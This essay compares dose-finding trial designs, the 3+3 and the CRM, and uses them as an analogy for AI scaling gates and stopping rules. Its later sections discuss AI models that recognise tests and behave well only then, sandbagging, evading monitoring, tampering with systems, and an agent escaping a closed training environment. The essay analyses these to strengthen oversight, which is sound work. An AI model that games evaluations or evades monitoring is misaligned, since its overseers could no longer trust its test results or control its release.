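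According to Silva and colleagues' trial counts, 4 of the 79 patients (5 percent) in these expansion cohorts had a DLT. If all 79 had the same risk, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 1 to 12 percent. That is well below the roughly 20 percent that exact calculations suggest for the 3+3.

The low rate does not prove that the 3+3 chose the wrong dose. Seven of the eight trials also tested the next higher dose, and 14 of the 24 patients who received it had a DLT. That proportion probably overstates the true rate, since investigators stopped escalating because of these patients' DLTs, but it suggests that the next dose was too toxic in several trials. The CRM with a 25 percent target agreed with the published MTD in six of the eight trials. A likely explanation for the low rate is that the doses were too far apart and none of those tested had a DLT rate near 25 percent. If so,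 no design could have found a dose with that rate without an intermediate dose.

### A pooled comparison of 172 published trials

A 2016 review compared model-based and rule-based designs in 172 cancer trials published over two years. Only 11 of the trials were model-based, according to North and colleagues.

| | Model-based | Rule-based | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated below the recommended dose | 31% | 40% | 0.73 |
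| Patients with a DLT | 13% | 14% | |
| Trial duration | 26 months | 36 months | 0.25 |

The differences in underdosing and duration favor the model-based designs, but both are compatible with chance. If the two kinds of design did not differ, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in 73 percent of such comparisons for underdosing and 25 percent for duration. With only 11 model-based trials, a few unusual ones could change the average a lot. On a rough normal approximation, a ten-month difference with a p-value of 0.25 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 27 months shorter to 7 months longer. A real saving of ten months would be clinically relevant, as the review said, but these data can't establish that there was one.

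More trials would narrow that interval but would not make the comparison fair, because teams chose their designs rather than being randomly assigned one. Teams that choose a model-based design may be testing different drugs in different patients, and may have more statistical help.

*Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* shows how large such differences can be. It compares 61 published trials that used the time-to-event CRM, which gives partial weight to patients still under observation, with 76 that used the rolling six, a counting rule related to the 3+3. Investigators counted DLTs beyond the first cycle of treatment in 70.5 percent of the CRM trials and 6.6 percent of the rolling-six trials. Nearly all the CRM trials enrolled only adults, while about a third of the rolling-six trials enrolled only children. A longer observation period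 gives each patient more time to have a DLT and can make the trial last longer. A reader who simply compared DLT rates or trial durations would attribute both effects to the design.

Researchers' experience also conflicts with the idea that model-based trials are faster. *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* (Love, Brown and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 79 clinicians, statisticians and others with an interest in such trials. The most common theme in the free-text comments was that a model-based trial had been slower or larger than a typical 3+3. Some respondents said that the CRM's need for up-to-date data had delayed decisions. Only 40 percent of the people approached replied, and Love and colleagues, who favor model-based designs, warn that the sample may not be representative. They respond to the complaint that these designs need not make phase I smaller, because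 their benefit is a more accurate dose for later trials.

### Judging underdosing by a trial's own recommendation

Another problem with pooled comparisons of this kind is that they define underdosing as giving a patient less than the dose the trial itself recommended. When a 3+3 trial stops too early, it recommends too low a dose, and patients who received that dose count as correctly treated.

In the E7820 trial, the proportions of patients underdosed and overdosed depend on which dose is the MTD. Of the 24 patients in the escalation phase, 14 received less than dose 5, four received dose 5 and six received dose 6. If dose 5 is the MTD, 58 percent were underdosed and 25 percent were overdosed. If dose 6 is the MTD, 75 percent were underdosed and nobody was overdosed.

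The published figures therefore probably understate underdosing and overstate overdosing in 3+3 trials. CRM trials can have the opposite problem, because the CRM more often recommends a dose above the true MTD, especially when the target is high. Patients who received the true MTD then count as underdosed. Both errors make the CRM look worse on underdosing and better on overdosing, so the true difference in underdosing may be larger than the 9 percentage points in the 2016 review.

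### Trials of targeted drugs

*Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs from 2000 to early 2010, all of which had reached an MTD. The designs included the 3+3, modified versions of the CRM and, in many trials, accelerated titration, in which investigators raise the dose quickly in single patients until side effects appear and then treat larger groups. The table gives averages per trial, except for the number of dose levels, which is a median.

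| Design | Trials | Patients | Below the MTD | Above the MTD | Dose levels | MTD divided by starting dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 41 | 44 | 20 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Accelerated titration | 35 | 41 | 19 | 10 | 8 | 22 |
| Modified CRM | 6 | 38 | 23 | 4 | 10 | 30 |

On average, 23 patients in a CRM trial received less than the MTD, compared with 20 in a 3+3 trial. That was about 61 percent of all patients in the CRM trials and 45 percent in the 3+3 trials, so these trials do not show less underdosing with the CRM.

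However, the CRM trials started further below the MTD. Their MTDs averaged 30 times the starting dose, or almost five doublings, compared with nine times, or just over three doublings, in the 3+3 trials. The CRM trials therefore treated fewer than five patients below the MTD for each doubling, and the 3+3 trials more than six. This adjustment is crude, since a few very large ratios can dominate the averages. The result fits the simulations by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, in which a CRM that couldn't skip doses underdosed many more patients when the trial started further below the MTD.

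Teams probably chose a design partly based on the drug. Le Tourneau and colleagues suggest that teams choose faster designs when animal studies show a wide gap between the dose that works and the dose that harms, and keep to the 3+3 when the gap is narrow. If so, the drugs in the 3+3 trials were easier to overdose, which could explain part of why those trials treated an average of nine patients above the MTD, compared with four in the CRM trials.

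The way the 3+3 defines an MTD also explains part of that difference. A 3+3 trial usually finds its MTD by rejecting the next higher dose, so everyone who took that higher dose counts as overdosed. In a CRM trial, a dose at which two of six patients had a DLT can become the MTD. But the rules of the 3+3 do not fully explain an average of nine patients above the MTD. Without de-escalation, a 3+3 trial can treat at most six patients above the dose it recommends, and one of the trials treated 40. Some teams must have used de-escalation, departed from the rules or lowered the MTD later. Le Tourneau and colleagues mention a few trials in which investigators lowered the MTD because DLTs appeared after the official observation period.

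The review can't compare trial durations, because only 20 of the 84 trials reported their duration and none of the six CRM trials did. Le Tourneau and colleagues call their conclusions hypothesis-generating because so few trials used a model. They also note that earlier comparisons of real trials, which predate most targeted drugs, disagreed about both duration and underdosing. One of these, a 1999 report on trials in San Antonio, found that the CRM did not shorten trials.

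### How CRM trials have turned out

Six trials are too few to describe how the CRM performs in practice. *Adaptive dose-finding studies* (Iasonos and O'Quigley, 2014) covers 53 trials that used the CRM or a closely related design and were published between January 2003 and September 2013. The average trial tested five doses and enrolled 25 to 35 patients over two years.

On average, 18 percent of patients had a DLT. At doses above the MTD the average was 36 percent, so most of the patients who received too much were not at doses that harmed nearly everyone. This somewhat eases the fear that the model will send patients to very toxic doses, as happened in the prostate cancer trial in which half the patients had a DLT. But the average could still include a few trials like that one.

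Patients were also fairly concentrated around the recommended dose, with an average of 39 percent receiving it. This is within the range that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found for the CRM in simulations and above their range for the 3+3. But the simulated figures are for patients treated at the true MTD, while the trial figure is for patients treated at the dose each trial selected as the MTD. The CRM tends to select a dose that many patients have already received, so the trial figure would be fairly high even if the selected dose were often wrong.

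Iasonos and O'Quigley also report that 74 percent of patients received the MTD or a dose next to it. In a trial with five doses, that range covers two or three doses. If patients were spread evenly over the five doses and each dose was equally likely to be the MTD, 52 percent of patients would fall within it. The 74 percent is therefore less impressive than it sounds, though the CRM trials still did better than an even spread would.

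The summary results include no 3+3 group, so they don't show whether 3+3 trials of the same drugs would have done worse. Iasonos and O'Quigley conclude in their review that the trials confirm the safety of model-guided designs. The DLT rates support this only in the sense that serious toxicity was no more common than investigators had planned for.

### Newer reviews and the missing meta-analysis

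The most recent large review adds little to the comparison between the designs. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) examined 256 trials published from 2020 to 2022, about 10 percent of which used a model-based design. The proportion of patients with DLTs differed between designs by much more than chance would explain. Li and colleagues caution against reading this as a difference in safety, because CRM trials usually aim for a DLT rate of 20 to 30 percent, while a 3+3 trial usually accepts a dose with one DLT in six patients. A CRM trial that works as intended may therefore well cause more DLTs than a 3+3 trial.

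Almost half of the dose-escalation trials in that review never reached an MTD. Reviews that count patients treated above and below the MTD must exclude such trials, as Silva and colleagues and Le Tourneau and colleagues did, so their results may not apply to about half of current trials. Li and colleagues also conclude that the 3+3 works well in practice. Their data show that investigators can complete trials with it and that few patients have DLTs, but a trial that stops at too low a dose would look equally successful by those measures.

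*Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology*, a meta-analysis by Kimmelman and colleagues, combined 170 trials with 4,604 patients. It measured underdosing but did not compare the 3+3 with the CRM. On average, 32 percent of patients received the trial's recommended dose and 39 percent received less, close to the 40 percent in the rule-based trials of the 2016 review. Few of these pediatric trials used designs meant to give more patients the recommended dose. About one child in ten had a tumour response, and about one in fifty died from the treatment.

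No published meta-analysis appears to combine the results of the simulation studies either, and one would be hard to do well. A meta-analysis normally gives more weight to larger studies, but a statistician can increase the number of simulated trials from 1,000 to 10,000 in minutes without learning anything about other toxicity curves. The average would depend mainly on which curves, targets and versions of the CRM the original researchers chose.

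Real trials weakly support the claim that the CRM underdoses fewer patients. The 2016 review supports it, but the trials of targeted drugs do so only after a rough allowance for how far the dose had to rise. None of these reviews measures how often either design finds the right dose. Le Tourneau and colleagues say they could not evaluate accuracy. Silva and colleagues considered checking the recommended doses against later trials and approved doses, but could not do so for most of the 22 treatments because many never succeeded in later testing. Love and colleagues report that drug companies adopted model-based designs partly because inaccurate doses from 3+3 trials had led to failures in phase II and III. They do not say how many drugs failed for that reason, or how many failed after a CRM trial.

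## Stopping rules and model-based gates for AI scaling

Like investigators in a dose-finding trial, AI developers scale up in steps without knowing in advance where it becomes unsafe. They train each new language model with more computing power, data or practice than the last, and learn what it can do and how it fails mostly by testing it afterwards. They then have to decide whether to release it and whether to build a more powerful one.

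A stopping rule halts the next step if an observation specified in advance occurs. A model-based gate allows the next step only if a statistical model fitted to all the earlier steps forecasts an acceptable risk. The 3+3 design is a stopping rule and the CRM is close to a model-based gate, so comparisons between them may offer lessons for AI scaling. Nobody appears to have published this analogy with AI scaling in any detail, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

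| Dose finding | AI scaling |
|---|---|
| Dose | A scaling step, such as a larger training run or a wider release |
| Patient | One test or one use of the system |
| DLT | A serious safety failure, defined in advance |
| Target toxicity rate | The failure rate that the developer or regulator will accept |
| MTD | The most capable system whose risk is acceptable |
| Overdosing | Running a system beyond acceptable risk |
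| Underdosing | Forgoing benefit that a more capable system could have provided safely |
| Skeleton | The risk guessed for each step before anyone takes it |

Patients in a phase I trial consent to the risk and may benefit from the drug, whereas an AI failure can harm people who never consented. The DLT row is also an imperfect match, because most AI safety policies set limits on a system's capabilities rather than on the harm it has done. A drug trial would resemble them more closely if investigators stopped when the drug reached a set concentration in patients' blood, before anyone had a side effect.

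### Thresholds and forecasts in use

The first AI safety policies were close to stopping rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the earliest in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

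OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach. The company also acts before a model reaches a threshold. It reports that it strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology, and that it is now applying the same principle to cyberattack capabilities.

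Google DeepMind uses the same kind of reasoning. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that all three companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk is below some upper bound, and warns that the tests that can support this argument are running out.

Measuring whether a model has reached a threshold can be as hard as measuring toxicity in a small trial. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes one way to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much access raises the success rate. If 10 percent succeeded without the model and 20 percent with it, evaluators would need about 200 people in each group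 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by a standard sample-size calculation. A smaller study that found no significant difference would be weak evidence that the model was safe.

Anthropic has since relied more on written risk assessments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, has a chapter on risk reports and their review by outsiders. Anthropic describes the policy as a voluntary framework.

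Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a chain of claims about misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. One claim, based partly on experience with earlier models, is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. The CRM similarly counts patients who had no DLT at lower doses as evidence about a higher one. The main threat to this reasoning, which the report lists among its limitations, is that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

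A gate based on forecasts can give a different result from one based only on the newest released model, as a decision by Anthropic in November 2026 shows. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the future models it expected rather than by its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

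Developers can forecast how well a large model will predict text by training a series of much smaller ones, fitting a curve that relates computing power to how well each predicts text, and extending the curve. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used two steps. It predicted models' scores in a public ranking from their release dates, then used those scores to predict performance on tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. It made separate forecasts for low and high "elicitation", the effort put into tools and instructions to get the best out of a model. The same model can therefore have more than one level of capability, which complicates any comparison with a dose.

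*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, comes closest to sharing information the way the CRM does. Any one benchmark covers a narrow set of abilities and stops being useful once models score near the maximum, so the researchers combined many benchmarks in one statistical model. They used it to forecast capabilities and detect sudden accelerations.

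### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that rival companies could set common limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. It describes a model after pretraining, when the model learns from a very large body of text. In Pachocki's view, most methods in modern AI harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

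Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models' behavior and had better tools for monitoring it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI published scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models.

Pachocki's essay also contains a rough counterpart to the CRM's skeleton. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), OpenAI found that a model with a score of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. Past experience gives little reason to trust such guesses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted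 which abilities would appear at which score.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, took up the idea a week later in *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles: limits on AI's capability relative to people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose a value for it, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules. Without a value for the limit or a test for the safeguards, nobody can calculate how often the scheme would stop progress too early or too late.

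Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and called the measure an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes them.

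Pretraining perplexity does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems or writing working code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining perplexity but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining perplexity than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on perplexity could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

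This is a problem for both stopping rules and model-based gates, because the 3+3 and the CRM assume that risk does not fall as the dose rises. If perplexity is the dose and capability is a rough guide to risk, these AI models break that assumption. The history of OpenAI's models suggests that they are not exceptions. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

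Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond to a limit. A company could change its training to worsen the score without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which in his view carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company under commercial pressure may well look for ways round a limit, a problem that does not arise when the 3+3 rules are applied to bone marrow toxicity in tumour patients.

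Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Adding these measures would make a limit harder to game, but it would no longer be possible to rank every pair of models. One model may be better at evading monitoring and another at speeding up research, much as investigators testing two drugs together may not know which of two combinations is more toxic.

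AI capability may have no natural scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, compares Epoch AI's capability index to IQ, where a 15-point gain need not mean the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale. It compares text prediction to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence, but not linearly. Trialists can limit the size of each dose increase because doubling a dose has a definite physical meaning. A similar limit on increases in AI capability would permit different steps depending on which measure the developer chose.

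### Calculating what a rule tolerates

The 3+3 design has a target of about 20 percent that isn't written in its rules. A stopping rule for AI also has an implicit tolerance, which anyone can calculate if the rule is simple.

Suppose a developer may release a system only if it has no serious failure in n independent tests. If the true failure rate is p, the system passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, that is

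0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366.

A system that fails in 1 percent of uses has a 37 percent chance of a perfect score. In a million similar uses, it would fail about 10,000 times.

| True failure rate | Passes 100 tests | Passes 300 tests | Passes 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 3% | 5% | 0.01% | 0% |

A rule that allows no failures in 100 tests is equally likely to pass or fail a model whose true failure rate is 0.69 percent. With 1,000 tests, that rate falls to 0.07 percent. A model can therefore have a nonzero failure rate and still pass, and how high that rate can reasonably be depends entirely on the number of tests.

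Detecting rare failures takes many tests. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, a developer needs 299 tests if the failure rate is 1 percent, almost 30,000 if it is one in 10,000, and about three million if it is one in a million. Stricter testing can also block systems whose failure rate the developer would accept. A rule that blocks a system after any failure in 300 tests will block one with a failure rate of 0.1 percent about a quarter of the time.

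The figures look worse when a developer applies the rule at every step. Suppose five successive systems have true failure rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3 percent, and society will accept 0.5 percent, so the best outcome is to stop at the third system. As in the 3+3 without de-escalation, the developer moves up after each pass and stops for good after the first system that does not pass. Multiplying the chances of passing gives the results below.

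| Rule at each step | Stops too early | Stops at the right system | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 100 tests | 55% | 28% | 16% |
| No failures in 300 tests | 91% | 9% | 0.4% |
| At most one failure in 300 tests | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| At most two failures in 300 tests | 21% | 46% | 33% |

With 100 tests, the rule stops too early much more often than it goes too far, as the 3+3 did in the earlier five-dose example. Allowing one failure in 300 tests improves all three figures but needs three times as many tests. The choice between the last two rules depends on how much worse it is to go too far than to stop too early, which the calculation cannot determine.

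Dose-finding statisticians calculate or simulate how a design will behave before a trial starts, and AI developers and regulators could do the same for a proposed limit. They could include cases where risk jumps, where every system is safe, and where even the first system is dangerous. As in dose finding, the results would depend on the cases chosen, so someone other than the limit's designer should choose some of them.

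The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and AI tests often aren't. Suppose the 100 tests are ten variations on each of ten situations, and the system behaves the same way in every variation. Then only ten tests are independent, and a system that fails in 1 percent of situations passes all of them about 90 percent of the time. Copies of a model also share its flaws, so failures after release may happen in many places at once, unlike DLTs, which are scattered among unrelated patients.

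### What earlier results can add

The 3+3 design makes no use of results from lower doses, and part of the CRM's advantage comes from using them. An AI developer that judged each model only by its own tests would discard evidence in the same way. If the rate of attempts to evade monitoring had risen across three earlier models, finding no attempts in a small set of tests on the fourth should not fully reassure the developer.

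However, the dose-finding evidence supports only a modest version of this lesson. The i3+3 also bases each decision on the current dose, yet it performed about as well as the CRM, so the 3+3's larger fault seems to be that it stops early and never goes back. This is an argument for letting an AI developer retest after a failed result, provided that the developer collects enough new evidence and cannot repeat the test until the system passes.

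Earlier results are also harder to use in AI because what is being tested changes. A drug is the same substance at 3 mg and 6 mg, but a new AI model may differ from its predecessor in design, data and reinforcement learning, and retraining a model after a failure in effect creates a new one. Results from the old model are relevant only as far as the new one resembles it. Anthropic's August report addresses this partly by examining whether the particular training processes could have caused misalignment, in addition to relying on experience with earlier models.

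### Where the analogy fails

To estimate each dose's toxicity, the CRM relies on some patients having DLTs, which doctors can usually treat. But no trial could acceptably include even a few of the worst AI failures, such as a system that escapes human control or helps someone cause mass deaths.

When no failures have been observed, a risk model's estimate depends heavily on its prior. Suppose a system has no failures in 100 tests. A statistician who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would estimate a rate of about 1 percent. One who began with a prior equivalent to one failure in 1,000 earlier tests would estimate 0.09 percent, about one-eleventh as high. In Oron and Hoff's simulations, a pessimistic prior could keep the CRM away from the right dose even after 32 patients, although those trials produced DLTs that could help correct the prior.

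Developers can learn from less serious incidents instead. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its risk rating for smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It is unclear how much developers can infer from those incidents about the chance of a catastrophe, because the two may have different causes. In dose finding, the mild side effects that precede a DLT are at least caused by the same drug in the same patient.

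AI capabilities may also rise abruptly. Suppose a dangerous task has 50 steps, all of which must go right, and each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before. If the error rates are 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 percent, the models complete the task 0.5, 8, 28 and 53 percent of the time. A rule that counts completed tasks gives little warning, because the first model would probably fail all of 100 attempts, while the third succeeds in more than a quarter of them. A forecast fitted to the errors per step could predict the rise, but only if the evaluators knew which steps mattered and errors at different steps were independent.

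In Ruppert and Shoben's simulations, the 3+3 did better than the CRM when toxicity jumped sharply between doses. That advantage may not carry over to simple rules for AI, because a 3+3 trial detects such a jump by giving the dangerous dose to three or six people and observing them. A developer would need tests that reveal the danger without causing the harm.

Forecasts also fail when a trend changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. A straight line fitted to earlier scores would have predicted only about half of the gain over the next two years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several curves on data they had not been fitted to and found strong evidence of acceleration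 in three of four measures. The essay on measurement scales questions whether such agreement is independent confirmation, since two measures can share the same flaws. Checking a curve against later data is still a sensible safeguard, though dose-finding trials are usually too small to use it.

A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. In its August report, Anthropic concedes that its models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, as a subject for further research. Suppose a system recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. A failure rate of 1 percent in ordinary use then appears as 0.1 percent in testing, and the system has a 90 percent chance of passing 100 tests. Running more tests of the same kind makes the estimate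 more precise but does not correct this bias, which also affects any model-based gate that uses those tests.

AI scaling also has few steps. Each new model may go through thousands of tests, but it provides only one observation of how risk changes between generations, and a developer has only a handful of comparable earlier models. In Hinsley's simulations with three doses, most versions of the CRM were no more accurate than the 3+3. Stepping down can also be harder. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose parameters it has published for anyone to copy.

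### The case for rules and the case for forecasts

A fixed rule is easy for outsiders to check and hard for insiders to argue away. If the rule is "no escapes in 1,000 tests", an inspector only needs to count the escapes in the test records, and a company that wants to continue after an escape has to break the rule openly. This matters because stopping puts a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, "at a real competitive cost", according to Altman and Brockman's post, which Constantin quotes. Someone who wanted to avoid that pause could have used an elaborate forecast to justify continuing.

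Outsiders have more trouble checking forecasts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A reader can't rerun an assessment like this the way a statistician can rerun a CRM from a published skeleton and a list of DLTs.

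But companies can change fixed rules too. The August risk report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and Altman and Brockman want limits that evolve. Such changes can be justified, since a threshold set too high or too low does harm. Discussing Anthropic's move to version 3.0 of its policy, GovAI concluded that, on balance, it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not follow in practice. A hard stop protects people less than its wording suggests if the company would abandon it under pressure.

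A forecast can use all the evidence and lets a developer act before the danger appears in a test. Anthropic's November decision about AI research is an example. A forecast can also include a degree of uncertainty, whereas a rule gives only "continue" or "stop". This is less useful when the uncertainty is stated in words, because "very unlikely" could mean 1 percent to one reader and 10 percent to another, and nobody can later check it as strictly as a number.

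Forecasts may become more important as tests become less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has warned that commitments to act at set thresholds depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations are not on track to be good enough for this. When a test can no longer tell a safe model from a dangerous one, a rule's default decides the outcome. A rule to stop unless the tests rule out danger would block every new model, while a rule to continue unless they find danger would block none. Forecasters could still use other evidence, although poor tests would leave them with less of it.

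### A forecast under a hard stop

Dose-finding trials already combine the two approaches. Most CRM trials follow the model within fixed limits, such as a ban on skipping doses and a rule that ends the trial if even the lowest dose seems too toxic. AI scaling could use a similar arrangement.

1. Before a training run, the developer uses results from all earlier models to forecast the new model's capabilities and failure rates, as numbers with ranges, and gives the forecast to an outside body.
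2. The run goes ahead only if the forecast puts the chance of exceeding the accepted risk below a set figure, such as 5 percent.
3. The run cannot exceed the largest earlier one by more than a set factor, however favorable the forecast.
4. Work stops if one of a short list of events occurs, such as an escape from a closed environment, or if test results fall outside the range of the forecast.
5. The outside body decides whether work can resume, under conditions that it published beforehand.

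The hard stop applies even if the forecast is wrong, and the fourth step makes a surprising result a reason to stop even if no one has been harmed. In Oron and Hoff's example of a 15-dose CRM trial, the team called a halt on its own judgment. A rule of this kind would have required it.

Requiring a system to pass both a forecast and a stopping rule catches more dangerous systems but also blocks more safe ones. Suppose the forecast wrongly approves 20 percent of dangerous systems, the stopping rule allows no failures in 100 tests, and the two make their mistakes independently. A dangerous system with a failure rate of 1 percent then passes both 7 percent of the time. But if the forecast also wrongly blocks 10 percent of safe systems, the combination blocks 19 percent of safe systems with a failure rate of 0.1 percent. Ruppert and Shoben's tighter safety rule for the newer dose-finding designs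 involved a similar trade-off.

The 7 percent figure is also optimistic, because the forecast and the stopping rule may fail on the same systems. A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test could have as much as a 20 percent chance of getting past both. The hard stop therefore needs evidence that the forecast did not use, such as incidents in ordinary use or tests that the developer has never seen.
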